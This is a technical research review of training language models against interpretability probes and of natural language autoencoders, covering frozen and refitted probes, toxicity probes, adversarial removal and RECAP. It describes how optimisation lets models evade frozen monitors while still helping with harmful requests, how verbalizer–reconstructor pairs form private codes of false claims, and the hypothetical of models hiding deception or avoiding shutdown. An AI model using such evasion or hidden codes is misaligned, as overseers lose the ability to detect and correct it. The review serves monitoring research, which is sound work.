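For a single linear probe, every token that scores above the margin gets the same hinge-loss gradient with respect to its activation, a constant multiple of $w$, whether the text is harmful or not. Suppose harmful tokens score +2 on average and benign ones −2. Shifting every activation so that all scores drop by 3 gives averages of −1 and −5. A typical harmful token then has zero loss, but the two classes are still 4 apart and the model can keep writing the same answers.

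The researchers tracked the scores over training and found that both classes moved down together. The harmful average crossed the fixed boundary, and the probe stopped flagging harmful answers. A plot of Llama's activations over the first five steps shows both classes shifting along $-w$ while remaining separable. As with the shared shifts in ordinary updates, a new threshold might have restored much of the probe's performance, but the researchers report no AUC for the old probe on the new activations.

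The experiment has no run without the penalty, but simply removing the penalty would be uninformative. The remaining KL term would already be at its minimum of zero when training started, so the model would not change. The penalty therefore caused the shift, directly or indirectly. With a frozen probe, the direct effect is the better explanation, because the activations moved along $-w$ while much of the harmful behaviour persisted.

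Training against updated probes changed the model's behaviour a great deal, and any training that made the model equally harmless might have moved its activations just as far. A useful control would test the original probe on models made safe by other means. The researchers trained such models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They compared the behaviour and utility of the DPO and probe-trained models, but did not compare how well the original probe worked on each.

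### What refitting changes

A refitted probe cancels a common shift by adjusting its offset, and the penalty returns. The model can then lower it in three other ways:

- It can write less harmful answers.
- It can encode harmful and benign texts so similarly that no probe separates them.
- It can encode its own harmful answers differently from the BeaverTails answers used to fit the probe.

The lower StrongREJECT scores mainly support the first possibility. The second would be collapse, and the third would let harmful answers continue unnoticed. Both could still have happened to a small extent.

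In his defence of such research, Nanda writes that gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to reduce the loss, so an intervention only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn. For these models, a common shift was easier than changing behaviour. Refitting the probe made the shift useless, so changing behaviour became the easiest remaining option.

Over the 50 steps, the updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° from their original direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* interprets this as the probes following the representation. Some of the turning may come from the fitting itself, because many directions can separate two classes about equally well in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the toxicity experiments described below, ten probes fitted to the same unchanged model on different samples had an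 average cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 76°. The harmfulness probes used the same labelled texts throughout, which should limit this effect. But a continuously updated linear probe received 2,000 further optimiser steps after every model update, compared with 5,000 in its initial fit, so it might have kept turning even if the activations had not changed. Repeating the same refits on the original model, without updating it, would measure how much the probes turn from fitting alone.

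### Fresh probes after training

Newly trained linear probes could still separate harmful from benign answers after the models were trained. Before training, their AUC was 0.88 on the original Mistral and 0.89 on the abliterated Llama. Afterwards, it was between 0.84 and 0.90 in all twelve combinations of model, detector and way of handling the probe. For dishonesty, it was 0.99 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 after. The runs with a frozen probe therefore show drift, and those with an updated probe show changed behaviour, both without a substantial collapse.

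Training against the polytopes may have lowered the AUC slightly. All six polytope runs ended 0.02 to 0.04 below the original model, while the six runs against a single linear probe stayed within 0.01 of it. With 250 test answers per class, an AUC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.015, so no single drop is convincing, but the AUC fell in all six polytope runs. If the largest drop, from 0.88 to 0.84, were real, the separation between the classes would have shrunk by about 15%.

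These AUCs come from the best layer of each model, which may not be the layer that the penalty acted on. A drop in readability at one layer would not show if another layer remained readable. The researchers also fitted fresh probes at every layer and step. Their accuracy stayed high almost everywhere, but some later layers became harder to read when training used retrained probes.

The tests also focus more on text the model reads than on text it writes. In the main test, the trained model processes answers from a dataset, and the probe separates the harmful ones from the benign ones. This doesn't establish that a probe would catch a harmful answer the trained model writes itself. The probe may also be responding to particular words rather than to harmful meaning. In one example, a fresh probe gave its highest scores in a dessert recipe to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign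 that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the word alone could explain the scores. A text-only classifier would be a useful control here too.

Results on other data were similar, with one drop of 0.06 for Mistral's polytope run on answers to the fine-tuning prompts. On MASK, the benchmark that showed the gains in honesty, training largely preserved monitorability, but fresh probes were mediocre from the start. Their AUC was 0.73 on the original Qwen and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

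### Recipes instead of refusals

The trained models rarely refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers at the selected checkpoints trained with continuously updated probes. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama defines "bomb" as a cooking term for an exceptionally flavourful dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas. Asked for text harassing a gay colleague, it writes a supportive message. Other answers look like compliance but contain nothing usable. One program for secretly mining cryptocurrency, for example, calls functions that don't exist. Disrupted text, such as endless repetition, made up a large share of answers, especially for Mistral, so some of the improvement in safety came from answers that were useless to anyone.

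This objective could naturally lead to reinterpretation, though that explanation is a conjecture. The penalty applies only to the answer's tokens and never specifies what a good answer is. Refusals were also rare in these models before training, so there were few to reinforce. If the penalty makes the model's internal state resemble the one it has when writing a benign tutorial, but the prompt still mentions a bomb, a recipe is a plausible continuation. The honesty runs didn't have this problem, and the Qwen model trained in them gave coherent answers that challenged false premises.

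The probe results don't establish that the model now represents the request as a question about cooking. It may still encode the request as harmful at the prompt's tokens and only write as if the request were innocent. To find out, researchers could fit probes for harmful requests on the prompt tokens before and after training, then alter the direction those probes find and see whether the model gives the instructions again instead of a recipe.

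Two further tests suggest that the change is real but shallow. In one, repeating the abliteration procedure on the continuously updated checkpoints changed their StrongREJECT scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. We would expect this difference if the updated models' safety didn't depend on refusing.

The researchers then fine-tuned the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The continuously updated polytope model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama's stayed at 0.12. Seventy-five optimiser steps on harmless text can't have taught the model how to help with crimes, so it must have kept the ability. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that further training easily overrides the small adapter that contains the safety training.

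### Toxicity probes and a control run

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) includes the control missing from the harmfulness experiments. Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, and fitted linear probes on its responses to toxic online comments. They trained each probe on the average activation at layer 20 for 500 examples, which a text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

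In the supervised runs, the model learned to predict toxic comments with a penalty $\lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ added to the loss, where $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity. A control run used the same data without the penalty. Held-out probes, fitted on other samples of the original model's responses, were not used in the loss.

| Supervised training | Toxic responses | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
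|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Compared with the control, the penalty lowered AUC by 0.032 for the single training probe and by 0.010 for the held-out probes. We would expect a larger drop for the training probe if part of the drift was specific to it. Fresh probes did as well as in the control or slightly better, so there is no sign of collapse. However, each result comes from one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe their metrics as noisy.

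The penalty had little effect. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced that to 35%. In a separate comparison of three ways to combine ten probes, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 changed the rate by at most three percentage points. One possible reason is that the gradient of a probability almost vanishes near zero, so once a shift has pushed the probe's estimate close to zero, even a large $\lambda$ adds little pressure.

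Wehner and Fritz believe that training mostly lowered the probe's scores and kept their order, so a new threshold would recover much of the accuracy. This fits the downward shift in the harmfulness experiments. The two studies seem to disagree about how badly a frozen probe fails because they use different measures. One reports AUC, which doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, and the other reports scores relative to a fixed boundary.

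In the preference runs, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Either a probe or the text classifier marked the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and DPO then trained the model on these pairs. Without DPO, 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

| Who chose the pairs | Toxic responses | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
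| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes lost the most accuracy in the run that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. The set-up gives this explanation little support, because the probe labels the pairs only once, before training starts, and the loss then depends only on the probabilities of the texts. The loss rewards neither moving activations away from the probe's direction nor preserving that direction, so any drift in the probe-labelled runs is incidental.

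The low figures for the classifier run may come from how they were measured. Fresh probes did worse than frozen held-out ones in that run. A well-fitted fresh probe could at least match the frozen one, so this suggests there were too few labelled examples. Only 11% of that model's responses were toxic. If the AUC came from the same 100 responses as the toxicity rate, it was based on 11 toxic examples and had a standard error of about 0.07. The remaining toxic responses may also be borderline cases that are harder to detect, so the three rows don't compare probes on equivalent responses.

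Using ten probes instead of one had no clear benefit in supervised training. In preference training, it raised the held-out AUC from 0.938 to 0.994, but Wehner and Fritz estimate that it took ten times as much compute. They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary where probes can be retrained, since fresh probes usually recover high accuracy.

### Classifiers that recovered erased attributes

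The distinction between defeating one detector and removing information predates language-model monitors. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted classifiers that ignore an author's race, gender or age. They trained a small recurrent network to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict the protected attribute from the first one's representation. With $c$ for the task classifier, $y$ for the task label and $z$ for the attribute, the encoder $h$ was trained on

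$$\min_{h,\,c}\ L(c(h(x)),\, y) - L(\text{adv}(h(x)),\, z),$$

so it gained whenever the adversary did worse, while the adversary kept learning.

The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which was chance on this balanced data, and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. The new classifier recovered the attribute in every case.

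| Task and attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary | Share of the above-chance accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

On tweets that neither network had seen, the figure for race under the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger adversaries, more weight on the adversarial term and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. Periodically restarting the adversary from new weights did not improve on these methods.

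The adversary probably did worse than the new classifier because the encoder changed each time the adversary learned where the attribute was, whereas the new classifier could train on a fixed encoder for as long as it needed. So the score of a detector inside the training loop is poor evidence of what the representation contains, even when the detector keeps learning. Elazar and Goldberg's test with a new classifier is the same as fitting a fresh probe.

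Elazar and Goldberg's objective did remove information, unlike the penalties on harmfulness and toxicity, which left fresh probes nearly as accurate as before. One reason may be that their encoder was rewarded directly for making the attribute unpredictable. A harmfulness penalty disappears once the model's own answers look benign, even if the model still represents the difference between harmful and benign text. Elazar and Goldberg also trained a small network from scratch for at least 50 epochs, while the harmfulness runs made 50 updates to a model that had already been trained extensively.

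### Whether to train on interpretability signals

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the basic objection in 2022, arguing that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the passage. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this objection into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method behind it or on the techniques that reveal that method. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique". Developers use the techniques that reveal a model's method to learn that it is misbehaving, and he worries that training on them destroys this evidence when they most need it.

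The frozen-probe runs support the objection, since anyone relying on the old probe would have thought the problem was gone while the models still helped with harmful requests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* acknowledges that some other training set-ups have also taught models to evade detectors. However, fresh probes kept working even after the penalty had made the old one unreliable, and refitting during training made the models safer. Both results are evidence against an absolute rule.

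A more conditional position is that the outcome depends on what the probe detects. Suppose a model has a strong incentive to behave in some way, such as avoiding shutdown because that helps with almost any goal. If the probe detects only a superficial correlate of the behaviour, training will break the correlation. If it detects something the behaviour requires, the model can't evade the probe without losing the behaviour. On this view, trainers need a reason to expect the detected feature to withstand optimisation better than the misbehaviour does, and they usually don't have one.

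The experiments test this position only weakly. The frozen detector still failed when 16 nonlinear probes replaced its single linear one, and ten toxicity probes did no better than one in supervised training. But adding classifiers at the same layer, fitted on the same kind of labels, doesn't make a detector deeper in the intended sense. Showing that a detector is deeper would require evidence that the model can't produce the behaviour without the feature, and neither study tested for this.

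*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues for a third option, which is to train against probes but keep refitting them. Nanda favours research on using internals in training, but refitting worries him more than training against a frozen probe. He argues that a frozen probe can probably be replaced after training, whereas regularly retraining the probe may produce models whose representations no probe can read easily. He also suspected that refitting would make the training more effective, and the harmfulness results support this.

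So far, the loss of readability he expects has been small where the penalty targeted behaviour. In the harmfulness runs, the best-layer AUC fell by at most 0.04 on the main test and by 0.06 in one case on other data, although the weaker results at later layers in the retrained runs fit his concern. Elazar and Goldberg's results are a stronger warning, because their adversary adapted throughout training and removed between 16% and 59% of the above-chance accuracy that a new classifier would otherwise have had. Much longer training against a refitted probe could also make a language model less readable. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers leave open whether their results would hold under stronger optimisation.

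Nanda finds rewards that use a probe without passing a gradient through it less worrying, though he thinks they could still break the probe. One commenter on his post guesses the opposite, that reinforcement learning would teach a model to avoid many probes at once, while a gradient through one probe would mostly defeat that one. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning, and Wehner and Fritz's preference runs used the probe only before training began.

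Another commenter objects less to the research than to companies selling such training to frontier developers, because the commenter thinks interpretability should be kept as a test and never used in training. Nanda replies that he would be surprised if Goodfire, the interpretability company in question, planned to do that. His post argues that the value of interpretability as a test is not yet settled, and says that he does not trust any existing lie detector. He also thinks frontier companies won't change their training systems soon because it would be too much trouble, although a commenter estimates that it would take a few days.

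The case for refitting is weakest for the behaviours both sides care about most. A fresh probe needs labelled examples, which are easy to get for harmful or toxic text because anyone can read the text and judge it. For honesty, the researchers used a dataset in which models were instructed to deceive. If a model deceived its developers on its own initiative and hid it, the developers would have no reliable labels for refitting the probe during training or for checking afterwards whether a fresh one still worked.

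## False explanations that still reconstruct the activation

An explanation can be wrong even when the target model hasn't changed and its activations have lost no information. The fault then lies in the autoencoder, because false text can identify an activation and earn the reconstruction reward as well as true text can. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the round trip tests only whether the text is sufficient to identify the activation.

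### Grounding and truth

Dingeto tests explanations one claim at a time. He changes a single claim $c$ in an explanation $z$, leaves the rest alone, and calls the edited text $z_{\neg c}$. The grounding of the claim is the resulting drop in the rescaled reconstruction score:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.05. Grounded and ungrounded claims can each be true or false, which gives four cases.

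| | True of the text | False of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The reconstructor relies on a correct claim. | The reconstructor relies on a wrong claim. |
| Not grounded | The claim is correct but hardly affects the score. | The claim is invented, and the score doesn't penalise it. |

In one of Dingeto's synthetic stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation scores 0.94 on reconstruction even though it puts her at the market with a mirror, then has her paint and find a shell.

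| Explanation | Story | Drop when flipped | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
| market | forest | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | false, grounded |
| shell | bead | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

Three false claims affect the score more than the only true one, which barely changes it. "Paint" matters most, even though the story doesn't mention Mia's activity until after the point where the activation was read, so the activation can't contain that information.

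### How a private code can form

A private code is false wording on which the pair's own reconstructor relies. The simplest kind would be a consistent relabelling. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the object is a compass. A reconstructor trained on those texts learns to answer "mirror" with the activation of a compass story. More generally, let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the words for objects. If the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to its words and the reconstructor undoes it, then

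$$R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),$$

and the reconstruction error is exactly the same. Twelve objects allow about 479 million such labellings, of which one is true. Only the warm-up on correct descriptions, and any penalty for moving away from it, favours the true one.

Dingeto publishes no dictionary for his codes, so they may be less systematic. The word "paint" suggests another way such codes could arise. His warm-up used descriptions of whole stories, so the verbalizer learned to name an activity and an ending that it had no information about. With eight activities to choose from, the choice of word can carry up to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits about something else. In a second scenario, set in a marketplace, one code appeared in place of a detail of this kind.

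Image-translation networks had already shown similar behaviour. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs, penalising any difference between the original and returned photographs. The returned photographs contained details that the maps didn't visibly show, such as a pattern of black dots on a roof that the map rendered as plain grey. The first network had encoded these details in tiny variations in the map's colour. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range to the map, or saving it as a JPEG, spoiled the reconstruction.

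In "CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography", Chu and colleagues explain that many photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to restore the photograph. A short explanation of an activation likewise contains too little to restore the activation. But CycleGAN hid the missing information in a nearly invisible signal, whereas anyone who knows the story can see that "mirror" is false.

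### Swapping the reconstructor

Codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard runs, three with the story template and two with the marketplace. The average reconstruction scores were between 0.71 and 0.86. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. This gap is a minimum for the share of claims that are both grounded and false, because

$$P(\text{grounded, false}) = P(\text{grounded}) - P(\text{grounded, true}) \ \ge\ P(\text{grounded}) - P(\text{true}).$$

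A false claim can be grounded without being a private code. If an explanation names the wrong king of the right dynasty, any reader still learns which dynasty the text is about, and changing the king to a footballer would make any reconstructor less accurate. Dingeto therefore rescored the explanations with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on the audited pair's output. Grounding in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor were simply worse, grounding would have fallen for both. The overall score dropped by 0.17 to 0.38.

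He repeated the swap with a reconstructor trained on differently worded descriptions, which shared only the slot words with the originals. The results agreed to within about 0.05 across three seeds, so the convention came from the co-trained pair, not the template's phrasing.

Missing information doesn't explain all the false claims. In the marketplace stories, fresh probes read some slots correctly 55–72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26%. The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the target model itself with auxiliary heads.

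These runs may overstate how easily codes form in practice, because the template makes the verbalizer fill every slot whether or not the activation contains the answer. Results were similar in an autoencoder for ordinary Pythia-160M, where 48% of the stated words were grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but only 6% were true. However, its average score was only 0.19, and Dingeto reports the swap only for the synthetic stories, so these words may not form a private convention.

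### The released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B

Dingeto also audited a publicly released autoencoder that reads layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B. On web text its explanations scored 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from them, and very few were grounded according to the flip test.

| Threshold | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
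| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The result depends heavily on careful editing. Dingeto tried two models as editors. One confined its edits to the intended claim in 68% of cases, but it often rewrote neighbouring text as well, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The figures above come from the other model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

Even so, 2% is a lower bound. The score compares whole activations, and one fact may account for little of an activation. Suppose a centred activation of length 1 is $g + c$, where $c$ encodes one fact, is perpendicular to the rest, and makes up a share $f$ of the squared length. If a flip leads the reconstructor to replace $c$ with an equally long $c'$, perpendicular to both $g$ and $c$, the cosine becomes

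$$(g+c)\cdot(g+c') = \lVert g\rVert^2 = 1-f.$$

The score drops by $f$, the fact's share of the squared length, so at a threshold of 0.05 a fact counts as grounded only if its share is more than 5%. Fewer than twenty separate facts could therefore pass at once, even with perfect reconstruction. If an explanation mentions a fact twice, flipping only one mention may leave the fact in the reconstruction.

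A control confirmed that the score is insensitive. When Dingeto appended candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by score, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%, but this is only a rough estimate because the two tests differ so much.

This failure seems to have a different cause from the one in the synthetic stories. Fresh linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. The rate for specific facts barely changed between layers 16 and 27. Most of the specifics were apparently missing from the activations, so the verbalizer generated plausible ones. A code would also require the specific claims to be grounded, and hardly any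 were.

"Not there" has to mean that these methods can't read the fact, because in principle an activation almost always determines its prompt. Some of the missing facts also become readable later in the network. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and applied the model's own output layer to activations from intermediate layers. The correct value ranked among the top 50 tokens 0.6% of the time at the tap and 10.1% of the time at layer 27.

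### What paraphrasing can rule out

If a pair encoded information in odd word choices or punctuation, rewriting the explanation would destroy it, as JPEG compression did for CycleGAN. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling the bullet points and translating the text into French. Each change lowered the explained variance only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Shortening the explanations or removing contradictory claims lowered it more, but those edits also remove information. In the Qwen audit, paraphrasing kept 89% of the score, while masking the content words left 4%.

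These results are good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but not against one made of false claims. A paraphrase or French translation of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror, so a reconstructor that had learned to decode "mirror" as "compass" could still work. Deleting claims gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, which would be surprising if false claims carried most of the information. Removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated false claims, as expected if the related ones conveyed the text's theme. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

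Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion on a released Qwen-based autoencoder. He gave the reconstructor competing explanations and recorded which one produced a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The activation's own explanation did better than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it did better than versions that differed in one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Paraphrasing an explanation worsened the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting another activation's explanation, so he found no sign that the explanations hid information in their exact wording.

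Denamganaï's test uses no threshold, so the low sensitivity of a fixed cut-off can't explain the poor result. However, he assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. If the claim he altered was already false, he compared two false claims, and there was no reason to expect the original to reconstruct the activation better. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones. But the test is easier than a human reader's task, because it compares the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which the reader never sees.

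Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their explanations contain false claims. For text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers advise reading explanations for their themes and confirming hypotheses by other methods. They could check only claims about the input text, so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning remains unknown.

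They also think that enough optimisation would probably produce hidden codes, even with the warm-up. Some early runs without the warm-up drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The warm-up prevented this in later runs.

### Starting from false descriptions

The warm-up teaches the verbalizer what an explanation should look like, so its content could matter a great deal. Independent researchers tested this by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. For one autoencoder, they asked Claude to write false descriptions of the warm-up texts.

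| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm-up | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average truth of claims after warm-up | 21% | 0.08% |
| Average truth of claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the reconstruction gap, but it did little to make the false explanations true. It also made the ordinary explanations less accurate, whereas in Anthropic's experiments the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

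Private codes are only one possible explanation. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false descriptions, and a few correct fragments may be enough for a good score. A third autoencoder, trained on only the final paragraph of each ordinary description, reached 0.67. The false claims might also vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. Flip tests with an independent reconstructor could distinguish these explanations, provided that it hadn't been trained on the same false descriptions, since that training could teach it the convention the tests are meant to detect.

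Training removed material that carried no information. When the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every warm-up description, it disappeared within 100 training iterations. Because the sentence never varied, it used up tokens without helping the reconstructor. A false claim can still help if it varies with the activation.

### Rewarding grounding or truth

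Dingeto trained the Qwen autoencoder's verbalizer with a reward for grounded claims, but this barely changed the share of its claims that were grounded. He tried two methods, training on the verbalizer's best samples and reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, which he measured clause by clause. At a threshold of 0.05, the share of grounded claims was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after the first method and 2.0% after the second.

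The verbalizer had changed how it divided its sentences. Suppose an explanation has four clauses, and flipping any one of them lowers the score by 0.02. At a threshold of 0.05, none counts as grounded. If the verbalizer joins them into one clause, flipping that clause might lower the score by 0.08, so every clause now counts as grounded even though the explanation contains the same facts. Even a reward without this loophole would not favour truth, since a private code is grounded by definition, whether or not its statements are true.

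Rewarding accuracy can make explanations more truthful, but it has side effects. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to judge the claims of a Qwen3-8B autoencoder. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. When they trained for 500 iterations without an accuracy reward and then added one for the last 50, checkable claims became considerably more accurate and the explanations only slightly vaguer. However, the verbalizer became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

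The judge in this experiment compared claims with the source text and with likely continuations. It ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. The reward therefore mainly improved claims that an auditor could verify by reading the transcript. It is unknown whether the other claims also became more accurate.

An explanation can be true and grounded but useless to an auditor because it only repeats the transcript. One of Bazzani and Mossing's variants took twelve neighbouring activations as input, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no explanation, explained 64% of the variance, against about 80% for the full method. An explanation can therefore get much of its score by quoting the text.

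### Why probes and rank measures miss a code

Fresh probes and rank measures (estimates of how many dimensions the activations occupy) depend only on the target model's activations. If the target model stays fixed, their results stay the same whatever convention the verbalizer and reconstructor use. They therefore can't distinguish the truthful pair from the coded pair in the relabelling example, because both pairs work from identical activations.

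A probe is useful when an auditor compares its output with the explanation. If the probe confidently reads "compass" where the explanation has "mirror", the explanation's claim is probably false. The auditor still has to change the word to learn whether the reconstruction depends on it, and swap the reconstructor to learn whether that dependence is specific to the original reconstructor. The auditor can't make this comparison for "paint", because the activation contains no activity for a probe to read.

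## Training the model to keep chosen content readable

To remedy collapse, stale probes and private codes, Dingeto proposes training the target model so that chosen facts stay readable at the tap. His method, RECAP, attaches linear heads there and trains them together with the model. It worked almost perfectly on his synthetic stories. On a real language model, it made the facts readable to probes, but explanations still conveyed only some of them.

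### The loss on the heads

RECAP minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}$, the next-token loss plus the heads' prediction error weighted by $\gamma$. The gradient passes through the heads into the model, so training can lower the loss by making the facts easier to read from the activation.

In the stories, the facts are the slot values. For ordinary text, the heads predict which of $K$ common content words occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which of them appeared eight tokens back. An auditor could find these facts by reading the text, but they suit an experiment because a program can label them without error.

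Any one word is absent from most stretches of 64 tokens, which affects the choice of loss. With $p_k$ for the head's probability that word $k$ occurred, and $y_k$ equal to 1 if it did and 0 if not, the loss for word presence is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\beta_k\, y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\right].$$

The plain version sets every $\beta_k$ to 1. The class-balanced version sets $\beta_k$ to the inverse of the share of windows that contain the word, up to a maximum of 100. For a word that occurs in 1.5% of windows, a head that always outputs 1.5% has an average plain loss of only 0.078 nats, so reading the activation can lower the loss very little. Under the balanced loss, $\beta_k$ is about 67 and the best constant output has an average loss of 1.38 nats.

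A head's own accuracy is weak evidence, because the head and the model adapt to each other during training. Dingeto therefore measures decodability only with fresh probes that were not used in training. For ordinary text, he fits them on 80% of a held-out set of sequences and tests them on the rest.

### Results on the synthetic stories

In all five runs, fresh probes read the designated facts with 100% accuracy. The next-token loss rose by 0.001 nats from about 0.27. Probes for the activity and the ending stayed at chance because the stories mention both only after the tap.

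Dingeto then trained a new verbalizer and reconstructor on each model's activations, using the same recipe that had produced private codes before. The explanations now gave the designated facts correctly almost every time. An independent reconstructor's scores on them were within about 0.003 of the original's, whereas the gap in the standard runs was 0.17 to 0.38. For the story about Mia, the verbalizer correctly gave her name, the forest and the compass, and changing any of these three facts lowered the reconstruction score by 0.32 or 0.33. It still wrongly said that she found an acorn instead of a bead, but that claim did not affect the score.

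He had expected codes to move to the slots without heads if only some slots had them. No codes appeared in any of three such variants, all with the same seed. He suggests that even one truthful channel might make truthful wording the easier solution for the pair, but he hasn't isolated the cause.

The stories are an easy test. The name, place and object have 44 possible values between them, and the activation has 256 dimensions.

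### The cost on Pythia-160M

For a more realistic test, Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens of varied text, with heads at layer 6. Dingeto also trained a control model on the same data in the same order, but without the heads.

| Designated words | Presence loss | Weight $\gamma$ | Added next-token loss (nats) | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
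| 8 | plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 64 | plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The control scores well above 0.5, probably because the topic of a text already makes some words more likely than others. For 64 words with the balanced loss, the added 0.010 nats raises perplexity by 1%. The 95% interval runs from −0.015 to +0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero or more than 3%. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%, which would be a serious drop in quality for a commercial model.

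Either crowding or the heavier weight on the head loss could explain this result. Separate directions for 512 words would take up two thirds of the activation's 768 dimensions, but the runs with 512 words also gave the head loss ten times the weight. The presence loss is an average over the words, so each word's share of it was about the same in both settings (0.1/64 and 1/512). The loss for the word eight tokens back is not averaged over the words, so it counted ten times as much. A run with 512 words and a lower weight on that loss would help to separate the two causes.

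A single author produced these results and tested RECAP only on models of up to 160 million parameters. Each balanced row in the table uses three seeds, and each plain row uses one. Next-token loss varied by as much as 0.06 nats between seeds, so the single-seed increases in loss are rough estimates.

### Heads that always predict "absent"

RECAP failed with 512 words and the plain loss. The heads reached a low training loss, but fresh probes could read nothing new from the activations. Most of the words are rare, so the heads could reach a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent.

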